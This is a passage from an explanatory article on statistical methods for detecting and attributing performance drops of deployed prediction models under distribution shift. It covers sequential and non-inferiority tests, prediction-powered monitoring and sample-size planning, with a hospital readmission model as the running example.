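| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, adapted training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first three rows, the team knew the source of the drop because they had created or selected the shift. They had withheld education from the employment model. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of being employed. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to the outcome part. Adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

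The age examples needed different repairs. For the model trained only on people up to 25, the team collected data on other ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. Where young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The team could not have chosen between these repairs from the table alone, because unfamiliar cases still account for most of the drop in the third row. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the two covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

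In the satellite rows, adapted training, which makes the model's internal features look alike in old and new images, reduced the covariate terms as intended. But the link between features and land use then differed between old and new images, so the total drop stayed at about 7 points.

The covariate part can also be large even when no better model exists. In another census example, Cai and colleagues found that employment was hard to predict for people aged 18 to 25, who may or may not still be in school. They therefore also decomposed the model's regret, which is its loss minus the loss of a model trained specifically for the same population.

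These estimates needed far more than 100 labels. Even with a simple average, estimating an accuracy of 61% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,400 labelled cases. With fewer, the outcome part of the Maryland drop would probably still be distinguishable from sampling error, but terms of 1 or 2 points would not.

### Which variables account for the drop?

The hospital can conclude from a covariate part of 4 points that its patients differ, but not whether age, diagnoses or recording habits are responsible. Feng and colleagues therefore add a second level to the analysis. They first split the drop into three parts: one due to baseline variables such as age and sex, one due to the remaining inputs given those variables, and one due to outcomes. At the second level, they give each remaining input a share of the second and third parts.

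To find the shares, they take a subset of variables and suppose that only those variables were involved in the shift. For the covariate part, the chosen variables take their target distribution, and the others follow from them as they did in the source. For the outcome part, the outcome probability may change only with the chosen variables, the baseline variables and the patient's original risk. They then ask how well this partial shift reproduces the change in loss across different kinds of patients:

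share explained = 1 − (average squared gap between predicted and actual change) / (average squared actual change)

In the two-group example, the outcome shift left the error rate unchanged for younger patients and raised it by 5 points for older ones. Suppose a partial shift in kidney disease predicts rises of 1 and 4 points. The average squared gap between predicted and actual changes is 2/5 × 1² + 3/5 × 1² = 1, and the average squared change is 3/5 × 5² = 15. Kidney disease therefore explains 1 − 1/15 = 93% of the variation.

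A variable's contribution depends on which variables were added before it, so the method averages that contribution over every possible order. This average is called a Shapley value, and it comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff. If kidney disease alone explains 60%, diabetes alone explains 30% and both together explain everything, kidney disease contributes 60% when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. Its share is therefore 65%, and diabetes gets 35%. With 16 diagnoses there are 65,536 subsets, so the team samples some of them and widens the intervals to account for the sampling error.

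Researchers applied this decomposition to a readmission model at a large safety-net hospital. The model had been trained on general patients, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. With 3,750 patients in each group, the analysis attributed most of the drop to covariate shift. Testing each variable's average would have helped little, because nearly all the averages had changed significantly. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

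In the other case study, a model that predicts who has public health insurance was 84% accurate on 3,000 people in Nebraska and 66% accurate on 6,000 in Louisiana. Outcome shift was the main cause, and income explained more of it than any other variable, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

Both studies produced a useful lead, but the intervals were too wide to rank the top two diagnoses at the hospital or the variables after income in the insurance data. The hospital study had nearly 40 times as many target patients as the second hospital in the running example. In later work on hypothesis tests, Singh and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, list the need for "unrealistically large datasets" among this method's weaknesses.

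### If the causal graph is known

Attribution is simpler when the analyst knows the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. Suppose age affects kidney function, and both affect readmission. The analyst can describe the data by three mechanisms: the distribution of age, the distribution of kidney function at each age, and the probability of readmission given both. The analyst can then replace one source mechanism at a time with its target version to see how much each contributes to the drop.

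Zhang, Singh and colleagues took this approach in *Why Did the Model Fail?* (2023). They treat attribution as a cooperative game in which the mechanisms are the players, and use Shapley values to divide the drop among them. The results are in units of performance and add up to the whole drop, which makes them easier to interpret than shares of variation. But the method does not provide confidence intervals, and its attributions depend on the graph being correct.

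Feng and colleagues simulated a shift in one variable that in turn influenced a second. An earlier method measured how much performance would change if each variable shifted first. This wrong assumption about causes led it to give more importance to the second variable. In a hospital, that mistake could lead staff to investigate how they record kidney disease when the real change was in their patients' ages. The 2024 method identified the right variable because it checks how well each supposed shift fits the pattern of losses. It still has to assume some form for the partial shifts, but a poor fit results in a low share.

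Few hospitals have an agreed causal graph for hundreds of diagnosis codes. A known graph is more realistic for an engineered system, such as a data pipeline in which each step feeds the next.

### Why the intervals fail at zero

A variable that does not contribute to a shift has a true share of zero, which is the lowest possible value because a share of explained variation cannot be negative. Singh and colleagues point out that the usual confidence intervals are not valid at this boundary. The hospital could turn a confidence interval for its error rate into a test, but doing the same with these intervals would produce too many false alarms.

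The square of an average is a simpler quantity with the same problem. Suppose an analyst measures a change in *n* cases, with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *σ*, and wants to estimate the square of the true average change. On average *x̄*² is too large by *σ*²/*n*, so the debiased estimate is *x̄*² − *σ*²/*n*. The usual formula for its standard error is 2|*x̄*|*σ*/√*n*, which is proportional to the size of the observed average change. If the true change is zero, *x̄* will sometimes be very close to zero, and the formula then gives a standard error of almost zero. The estimate is slightly negative in that case, and the confidence interval around it is too narrow to include the true value of zero.

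As a result, a nominal 90% interval contains the true value in only 78% of samples. A larger sample does not help, because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. Rejecting "no effect" whenever the interval excluded zero would give a false-alarm rate of 22% instead of 10%. Rejecting only when the whole interval lies above zero would cut the rate to about 0.04% but miss many real effects.

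The overall drop and its covariate and outcome parts don't have this problem, because they are differences between averages and can be positive or negative. Their intervals can still serve as tests, given enough data.

Another problem with the shares is that they are undefined when nothing has shifted, because the average squared change in the denominator is then zero. An analyst should therefore establish that there is a shift before asking which variables explain it, as Singh and colleagues do in their subgroup tests.

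## How can a test be limited to harmful change and repeated over time?

The second hospital doesn't want an alarm over a drop of one point, and it will go on collecting outcomes after its first 100 patients. A single test of "no drop" allows for neither. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores small drops and that the hospital can rerun after every patient. Their null hypothesis includes the tolerance, *ε*:

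*R*ₜ ≤ *R*ₛ + *ε*

Here *R*ₜ is the target risk and *R*ₛ is the source risk. With the second hospital's tolerance of 5 points, the limit is again 20%. The hospital could instead set a relative tolerance, such as a tenth more errors than before, or a fixed limit, such as at least 80% accuracy. The only restriction is that the loss must be bounded, as it is when every error counts as 1. If the loss were unbounded, a rare, enormous value could dominate the average, and no sample could rule it out.

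### An alarm made from two estimates

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, compute *U*, an upper confidence bound on the source risk.
2. After each new labelled target case, or each batch of them, compute *L*ₙ, a lower confidence bound on the target risk from the *n* cases so far.
3. Raise an alarm if *L*ₙ > *U* + *ε*. Otherwise, wait for more cases.

The hospital can keep the false-alarm rate at 5% by allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. With 20,000 source patients, *U* is about 15.5%, so the alarm goes off once *L*ₙ passes 20.5%.

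If the true drop is within the tolerance, *L*ₙ can exceed *U* + *ε* only if *L*ₙ is above the true target risk or *U* is below the true source risk. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability that at least one happens is at most 5%.

This test compares an estimate with a threshold. When it raises an alarm, *L*ₙ − *U* is a lower bound on the drop, so a hospital with *L*ₙ at 22% would learn that the model had lost at least 6.5 points. The second step is difficult because an ordinary confidence bound is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, and the hospital computes a new bound with every patient.

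### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

False alarms build up over repeated tests just as they do over many variables. If the hospital tests each month's patients separately at the 5% level and the model never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent months is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Testing all the accumulated data each month inflates the false-alarm rate more slowly, because successive tests share most of their patients. But if the true risk is exactly at the limit and the hospital keeps testing, an ordinary test will eventually reject. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the problem by simulating data with a true average of 0.6 and computing an ordinary lower bound, with a 10% error rate, at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about as often as intended, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least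 once soon exceeded 10%.

The hospital could correct for the number of tests, as in the Bonferroni correction. If it doesn't know how long it will monitor, it has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests. Halving the allowance each time leaves only 0.001% for the twelfth test. Making the allowance for the *i*th test proportional to 1/*i*² leaves 0.02% for the twelfth. Both corrections lose power because they don't account for the overlap between the samples.

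### A bound that holds at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to 1967. The definition differs from that of an ordinary interval only in where "for every *n*" stands:

- Ordinary intervals: for every *n*, P(interval *n* contains the true value) ≥ 95%
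- Confidence sequence: P(for every *n*, interval *n* contains the true value) ≥ 95%

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the risk is higher than some value *m*. After *n* patients with losses *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, the gambler's wealth is

*M*ₙ = (1 + *λ*(*z*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λ*(*z*ₙ − *m*))

where *λ* is the size of the bet. For *m* = 15% and *λ* = 0.5, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.425 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.925. If the true risk is 15%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and reject "the risk is at most 15%" as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

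Playing the game for every value of *m* at once gives the lower bound, which is the smallest *m* at which the wealth has not yet reached 20. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the general construction as inverting a family of sequential tests, which is also how tests and intervals are linked for a single sample.

The hospital needs stronger evidence to reject "no drop" if it wants to keep checking as patients arrive. With 22 errors in 100 patients, the wealth is 1.425²² × 0.925⁷⁸ = 5.5, well below the 20 needed to reject. The one-off test rejected "no drop" on the same data, but this test does not, unless a cluster of early errors had already taken the wealth to 20. The lower bound on the error rate is 12.4% instead of 15.4%. If the error rate stayed at 22%, the wealth would take about 175 patients to reach 20. Howard and colleagues report that their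 intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

A hospital that knows when it will stop monitoring can use a narrower interval than one that must stay valid indefinitely. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct intervals that are valid only between a first look and a last one. If the first look comes at 100 patients and the last at 1,200, a 95% interval extends about 2.9 standard errors to either side, compared with 1.96 for a single look. Another version is wider at the start and narrower at the end, like the O'Brien-Fleming designs used in clinical trials. The guarantee is approximate and requires a reasonably large sample at the first look, but the betting bound is valid from the first patient.

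### How long until the alarm?

The delay before an alarm depends mainly on how far the target risk is above the alarm line. With the line at 20.5%, even the best constant bet would need about 150 patients on average to raise an alarm if the true target risk were 30%, and more than 600 if it were 25%.

It also depends on when the model gets worse. If the risk changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average over all target cases so far. They use one of Howard and colleagues' bounds for this because the betting bound assumes a constant risk. After a long good record, the running risk can stay low despite a recent decline in performance. Suppose the model errs on 15% of its first 900 patients at the hospital and on 30% after that. The running risk reaches 20% only after another 450 patients, and the alarm comes later still.

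Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test the current risk, with the null hypothesis that it has stayed within the limit at every step. Late changes still take longer to detect, because a gambler who bets that the risk exceeds the limit can lose money while the model does well and then has to win it back. Setting the bets from recent cases only shortens the delay but makes the method more sensitive to chance runs of errors.

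They tested this on a stream of photographs into which they gradually mixed pictures of house numbers, with a 10% limit on the error rate for detecting those pictures. Comparing the average observed loss with the limit tracked the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate but raised alarms later. Multiplying the winnings, as in the formula above, gave the shortest delays among the methods with a guarantee.

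Whether to monitor the running or the current risk depends on what the hospital wants to detect. A bad fortnight during a staff shortage could push the current risk over the limit while the running risk stays well below it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* defends the running risk as a measure of persistent decline, but that defence is weak for a model that can harm patients within a fortnight.

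### Never a false alarm, or only rarely?

The tests so far limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Engineers often aim instead for a long average run length, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) also lists a compromise that limits the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period.

These goals can differ a great deal. Independent monthly tests at the 5% level have an average run length of 20 months, but they have a 46% chance of a false alarm in the first year and are certain to raise one eventually. A detector that raised its first false alarm in month 1 half the time and in month 39 the other half would also average 20 months. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) therefore adds a limit on early false alarms when comparing detectors by their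 delay. Without this limit, a detector could look fast merely because it often raises an alarm before any change has occurred.

*E-detectors* (2022) uses "false alarm rate" to mean one divided by the average run length, which is a frequency, not a probability.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of any false alarm often delays detection. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a simple way to convert their test to one that accepts occasional false alarms: start a new copy at every time step and raise an alarm when any copy rejects. If each copy has a false-alarm rate of *δ*, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/*δ* steps. With a new copy each month, a rate of 5% guarantees an average of at least 20 months, and a rate of 0.8% guarantees at least ten years. A copy that starts near the time of the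 change doesn't have to outweigh a long record of good performance.

If an alarm takes the model out of service, the hospital has reason to insist on a small chance of ever raising a false one. A false alarm every couple of years is acceptable if the only response is that someone reads 20 patient records.

### How many labels did the experiments need?

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes. One class made up 25% of the source data, and they varied its share of the target data from 10% to 90%. They used 1,000 source cases, a tolerance of 5 points and up to 2,000 target labels in batches of 50, and ran each setting 250 times. Detecting worse shifts took fewer labels. Tighter confidence bounds also reduced the number of labels required, and the betting bound required the fewest.

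The set-up implies roughly how many labels a test would need to detect a harmful shift. The classifier errs on 12.7% of source cases. When the smaller class grows to 90% of the target data, the classifier errs on 30% of target cases, and the best constant bet would need about 140 labels on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the smaller class grows to 75%, the error rate is 26% and the best constant bet would need about 380 labels.

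The size of the source sample limits which drops the test can detect. With 1,000 source cases, *U* was about 2.5 points above the estimated source risk, so a drop had to exceed roughly 7.5 points, not 5, for the test to reliably raise an alarm, however many target labels it used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the losses vary, would have put *U* about 4.3 points above the estimate. A developer with only 1,000 source cases would gain from collecting more of them, unlike the second hospital.

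On real images, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones, but not always as a person would. The team trained a small network on handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, moving the digit within the frame looked the mildest, but it was the only one that consistently set off the alarm. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. In another experiment, the team added fog to small photographs and monitored a model that returns a set of possible labels, counting a loss whenever the set left out the correct label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm.

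They also ran a method that looks for any change within the stream of target cases. It failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because every case came from the same altered distribution. A monitor that compares recent cases only with slightly older ones would likewise have detected nothing wrong at the second hospital, whose patients differed from the developers' patients from the first day.

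### Adding model-generated labels

Labels are scarce, but inputs are plentiful. Prediction-powered risk monitoring keeps the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and improves the estimates behind it by having a second model guess the missing labels. The guesses may be wrong, so the method uses the cases with true labels to correct them:

risk ≈ *η* × (average guessed loss, unlabelled cases) + (average true loss, labelled cases) − *η* × (average guessed loss, labelled cases)

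Suppose the second hospital also has 1,500 patients with unknown outcomes. Based on the guesses, the model's error rate is 17% for these patients and 16% for the 100 labelled patients. The true error rate for the labelled patients is 22%, so the guessed rate is 6 points too low. With *η* = 1, the estimate is 17 + 22 − 16 = 23%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because their errors cancel. Good guesses make it less variable. The method sets the weight given to the guesses, *η*, from earlier data, moving it towards zero if the guessed losses do not follow the true ones.

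The false-alarm guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the guesses or the kind of shift. It requires some true labels, and the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step must be random draws from the same population. This condition fails if, for example, outcomes for the sickest patients arrive first, and the correction then introduces error.

Each step in the experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, so the number of steps equals the number of true labels.

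| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, labels and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better guesses helped more; in the language-model task, the alarm came on average at step 509 with guesses from a small model and at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1. These reductions are modest given the 15 extra inputs per label. One reason is that the combined estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This wider range loosens the confidence bound, so the guesses help only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

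The team also allowed a total false-alarm rate of 25%, far above the usual 5%. They approximate the delay for a shift present from the start as proportional to ln(1/*δ*), where *δ* is the part of that rate allotted to the target bound. Cutting *δ* from 20% to 4% would therefore double the delay. The method gets somewhat more from each label. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no target labels, but they have to make an assumption about the errors in the guesses.

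### Reversing the burden of proof

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the model is fine, whereas in a non-inferiority test it is that the model is not. Drug trials use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. For the hospital, the null hypothesis becomes "the risk is at least 20%". The hospital rejects it, and so clears the model, when an upper confidence bound on the risk falls below 20%.

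With 22 errors in 100 patients, the second hospital cannot show that the drop exceeds its tolerance. It also cannot show that the drop is within its tolerance, because the 90% interval for its error rate extends up to 29.9%. The hospital can reject neither null hypothesis, so its choice of which one to test determines whether the model stays in use.

The table compares the two tests for a single sample of 100 patients, treating the source risk as exactly 15%.

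| | Alarm test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Risk is at most 20% | Risk is at least 20% |
| Errors needed to reject | 28 or more | 13 or fewer |
| Mistake limited to 5% | Flagging a model whose drop is within the tolerance | Clearing a model whose drop reaches the tolerance |
| Mistake that few data make likely | Missing a model that now errs on 30% of patients (30% chance) | Failing to clear a model that still errs on 15% (65% chance) |

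Neither test rejects if the model makes between 14 and 27 errors. With less data, this undecided range covers nearly every possible result. After ten patients, even zero errors would not clear the model, because a model with a 20% error rate gets ten in a row right 11% of the time. The hospital would need about 370 patients to have an 80% chance of clearing a model that has not changed.

The alarm test protects the hospital from needless interventions, so it suits a model with a good local record, whose removal would itself do harm. The non-inferiority test protects patients from a model that has become worse. It is easier to defend when a model has just arrived at a new site and has no local record to justify presuming that it works.

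The hospital can also monitor continuously under the reversed null hypothesis. Timans and colleagues describe a gambler who bets that the risk is *below* the limit, with each factor in the wealth formula changed to 1 + *λ*(limit − *z*). They point out that this clearance lasts only while the distribution stays the same. A model cleared in spring could fail in autumn, so the hospital would have to clear it again with new patients. The hospital also can't just repeat an ordinary non-inferiority test every month until the model passes, because a model exactly at the 20% limit would have up to a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year.

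## Does a yes-or-no answer need fewer data than an estimate?

A yes-or-no answer about a single accuracy figure needs about as many cases as a reasonably precise estimate of it. Testing whether two whole distributions differ can take far fewer cases than estimating how much they differ, but most of that advantage disappears once the user sets a tolerance for the difference. The sample sizes below assume a random sample that is analyzed once, and continuous monitoring needs more cases.

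### One accuracy figure

Suppose the second hospital knows that the source accuracy is 85% but does not know that the true target accuracy is 80%. The source risk *r*₀ is then 15% and the target risk *r*₁ is 20%. In a sample of *n* patients, the observed error rate is approximately normally distributed around the true risk *r*, with a standard deviation of √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no drop" when the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 15%. For a power of 80%, that threshold must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 20%. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for *n* gives

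*n* = [(1.645√(*r*₀(1 − *r*₀)) + 0.842√(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁))) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)]²

Here this is [(0.587 + 0.337)/0.05]², or about 342 patients.

An analyst who wants an estimate chooses a precision instead of a power. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a half-width of *h* requires *n* = 1.96² × *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*h*² patients. A half-width of 5 percentage points requires 246 patients, and 2 points requires 1,537.

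| Aim, when accuracy falls from 85% to 80% | Cases |
|---|---|
| Estimate target accuracy to within 5 points | 246 |
| Detect the drop, source accuracy known | 342 |
| Detect the drop, both accuracies estimated, two-sided test | 903 on each side |
| Estimate target accuracy to within 2 points | 1,537 |
| Show that the drop exceeds 3 points | 2,346 |

The estimate needs fewer patients than the test, 246 against 342, only because the two aims differ. With 246 patients, the interval would exclude 85% in only about half of all samples, so an analyst who used it as a test would have a power of about 50%. With 342 patients, the interval extends 4.2 points to either side, so an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop requires as many patients as an estimate to within 4.2 points. Halving either the drop to be detected or the half-width of the interval roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

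The number in the third row is larger because the source sample adds its own sampling error and a two-sided test needs stronger evidence. A one-sided test would need 711 cases in each sample. The second hospital's case is close to the second row because the developers checked the model on 20,000 patients.

The last row shows how a tolerance increases the sample needed to test a single number. With a tolerance of 3 points, the null hypothesis is that the risk is at most 18%, so the true risk of 20% is only 2 points above the limit instead of 5. The required sample grows by a factor of roughly (5/2)², or about 6. If the second hospital's true drop is the 7 points it observed, showing that the drop exceeds its tolerance of 5 would take about 2,530 patients. If the true drop were exactly 5 points, the test would have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, however many patients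 were included.

### Testing two models on the same patients

Source and target patients are different people, so their sampling errors add. A hospital can get a more precise comparison between the old model and a retrained one, because both models can make predictions for the same patients.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to check whether a language model has lost accuracy after engineers compress it to make it cheaper to run. Their test is a one-sided version of Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. It counts the cases that only the original model gets right, *b*, and those only the compressed model gets right, *c*. If the two models are equally accurate, *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

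The variance of the estimated difference is then approximately *p*/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases and *p* is the share on which exactly one model is right. For example, if two models are each about 50% accurate and *p* is 10%, the variance is a fifth of what it would be with separate samples. In experiments with several benchmarks, the test could distinguish real degradation of only 0.3 percentage points from noise.

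Suppose the retrained readmission model is 5 points more accurate than the old one, and exactly one of them is right for 10% of patients. A one-sided test then needs about 248 patients for 80% power. When the models' yes-or-no predictions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the hospital needs outcomes only for the 25 or so patients on whom they disagree. Needing fewer outcomes helps estimation just as much, because the estimated difference in accuracy, (*b* − *c*)/*N*, depends on the same 25 outcomes.

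### Small groups need large samples

With 100 patients, a test of "no drop" has about a 41% chance of detecting a 5-point drop and an 83% chance of detecting a 10-point drop, using the normal approximation. The exact test has slightly less power, at 35% and 79%.

These figures apply to a subgroup only if all 100 patients belong to it. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital needs twenty times as many patients overall. To detect a 5-point drop in that group, the hospital needs 342 of its members, or 6,840 patients in total. To estimate the group's accuracy to within 5 points, the hospital needs 4,920 patients in total.

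A sample of 100 patients would include about five from the group. If the group's source error rate is 15%, an exact test rejects only when the model is wrong for at least three of the five. Its power against a 10-point drop in accuracy is about 10%. Even if the model were wrong for half the group, the test would reject only half the time.

Checking many groups raises the requirement again. With twenty groups of equal size and a Bonferroni correction, the hospital needs about 720 patients per group, or more than 14,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in any particular group.

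Research on fairness has produced similar figures. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes. The method certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) maps this "no-power" zone for a classifier that approves or refuses people. If the classifier refuses 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the test can detect a disadvantage. Even if a group of 34 were treated like everyone else, all its members would be refused 2.8% of the time, which is too often for the test to count as evidence.

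The same limit applies when a hospital wants to clear a model for a subgroup. To show at the 5% level that the group's error rate is below 20%, the hospital needs at least 14 patients from the group, with no errors among them. If the group makes up 5% of patients, this takes about 280 patients overall.

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, pointed out in 2023 that minorities are more likely to form these small groups, and that models often perform less consistently on them. Evaluation is therefore least accurate where it matters most. In one set of census data, they had between 2 and 74 test cases for Black people in each age band, compared with 54 to 685 for white people. They proposed generating artificial test cases with a model trained on the whole test set, and found that this improved estimates for small groups. The artificial cases contain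 no new observations, though. They help only if patterns learned from other groups also hold for the small one, and after a shift that may be the very thing in doubt.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends collecting more data or pooling similar groups, treating a group as unresolved if its gap cannot be certified, and reporting the smallest gap that the sample could have detected. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looked for groups of patients on whom clinical models disagree. The strongest adequately powered signal came from the broad group of patients with a cardiac diagnosis, while estimates for smaller groups within it were less certain. A hospital may have to choose between a clear answer about a broad group and a less certain one about a narrow group.

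### When the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation is accurate for a sample of 342, where an exact test has about 79% power instead of the planned 80%, but it works badly in small samples. If the model makes no errors on five patients, the approximation gives an error rate of 0% plus or minus 0. The Wilson interval, which remains usable in small samples, runs from 0% to 43%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed cases many times, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior did much better, and they recommend either.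 They also note that a test based on the normal approximation is as unreliable as the matching interval, so switching from estimation to testing does not avoid this unreliability.

All these methods assume independent cases. If several of the hospital's 100 outcomes came from repeat stays by the same patients, they would usually contain less information than outcomes from 100 separate patients. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common adjustment for such clusters also gave poor coverage in small samples.

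### How many patients does clinical guidance ask for?

Researchers who check an existing clinical model on new patients (external validation) usually plan for precision instead of power. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) notes that these studies are not generally driven by hypotheses.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to choose an acceptable interval width for each performance measure, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest. Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, which happens to 43% of them.

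| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic (the same as AUROC) | 0.1 | 347 |
| Net benefit of acting on predicted risks above 30%, standardized | 0.2 | 407 |
| Observed number of events divided by predicted number | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope, which is 1 if predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate | 0.3 | 949 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients. Riley and colleagues consider this larger sample hard to justify because it would make the calibration curve only slightly more precise.

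To show why 100 patients are too few, they also simulated 100 studies of that size with a model whose predicted risks were correct. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. With so few patients, a hospital could easily mistake a well-calibrated model for a badly calibrated one, or the reverse.

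An older rule of thumb, from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. In the COVID-19 example, that means 233 or 466 patients in total. Riley and colleagues object that a fixed rule ignores the model and the setting, so it can lead to samples that are too large or too small.

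Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extend this approach to models that sort patients into two classes. They generally suggest an interval no wider than 0.1, or plus or minus 5 percentage points. For a model with 80% accuracy, their formula gives the same 246 patients as before. Estimating sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies, takes more patients because only those with the outcome count, which is the subgroup problem again. If the expected sensitivity is 80% and 15% of patients have the outcome, the study needs 246/0.15, or about 1,640 patients.

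Calculating the sample size needed to estimate a C statistic used to require trying one size after another. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) replaces the search with a direct formula that gives the same answers. Both methods rely on a standard-error formula that Whittle and colleagues also use. For a C statistic of 0.77 in 100 patients, 15 of whom have the outcome, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.13, which is wide enough to include the values of both a mediocre model and an excellent one.

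All these calculations depend on a guess about performance in the new setting, which is hard to make after a shift. If the hospital plans for 80% accuracy but the actual accuracy is 70%, 246 patients give an interval of plus or minus 5.7 points instead of 5. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* describes methods that account for this uncertainty. A researcher can choose a sample size that has a stated probability of giving the desired precision, or base it on how much the extra data would improve clinical decisions.

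Clinical guidance thus recommends several hundred patients for estimating the main measures, about as many as a test needs to detect a 5-point drop. For single performance measures, it does not support the idea that testing needs far fewer patients than estimation.

### Why exact equality is cheap to test

Testing has a large advantage when the question is whether two distributions are identical. Suppose the hospital sorts patients into *k* categories, such as combinations of age band, diagnosis and ward. The ℓ₁ distance between the source and target distributions is Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, where *q*ᵢ is the source share of category *i* and *p*ᵢ is its target share. Half of this distance is the share of patients who would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, where the share of older patients rose from a third to three-fifths, the distance was 0.53.

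If the hospital knows the source shares exactly, it needs on the order of √*k* cases to test whether the target shares are the same. Estimating every share takes on the order of *k* cases. With 10,000 categories, and ignoring constants, that is 100 cases for the test and 10,000 for the estimate.

Counting coincidences, or pairs of patients in the same category, shows how so few cases can be enough. Suppose all 10,000 categories are equally common in the source, but in the target half have vanished and the rest have become twice as common. A sample of 400 target patients contains 79,800 pairs. About 8 of those pairs would share a category if nothing had changed, but about 16 do after the shift. A hospital that raises an alarm at 14 or more coincidences would detect the shift roughly 70% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. It could not tell which 5,000 categories had vanished, because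 400 patients can fall into at most 400 of the 10,000.

### The price of a tolerance

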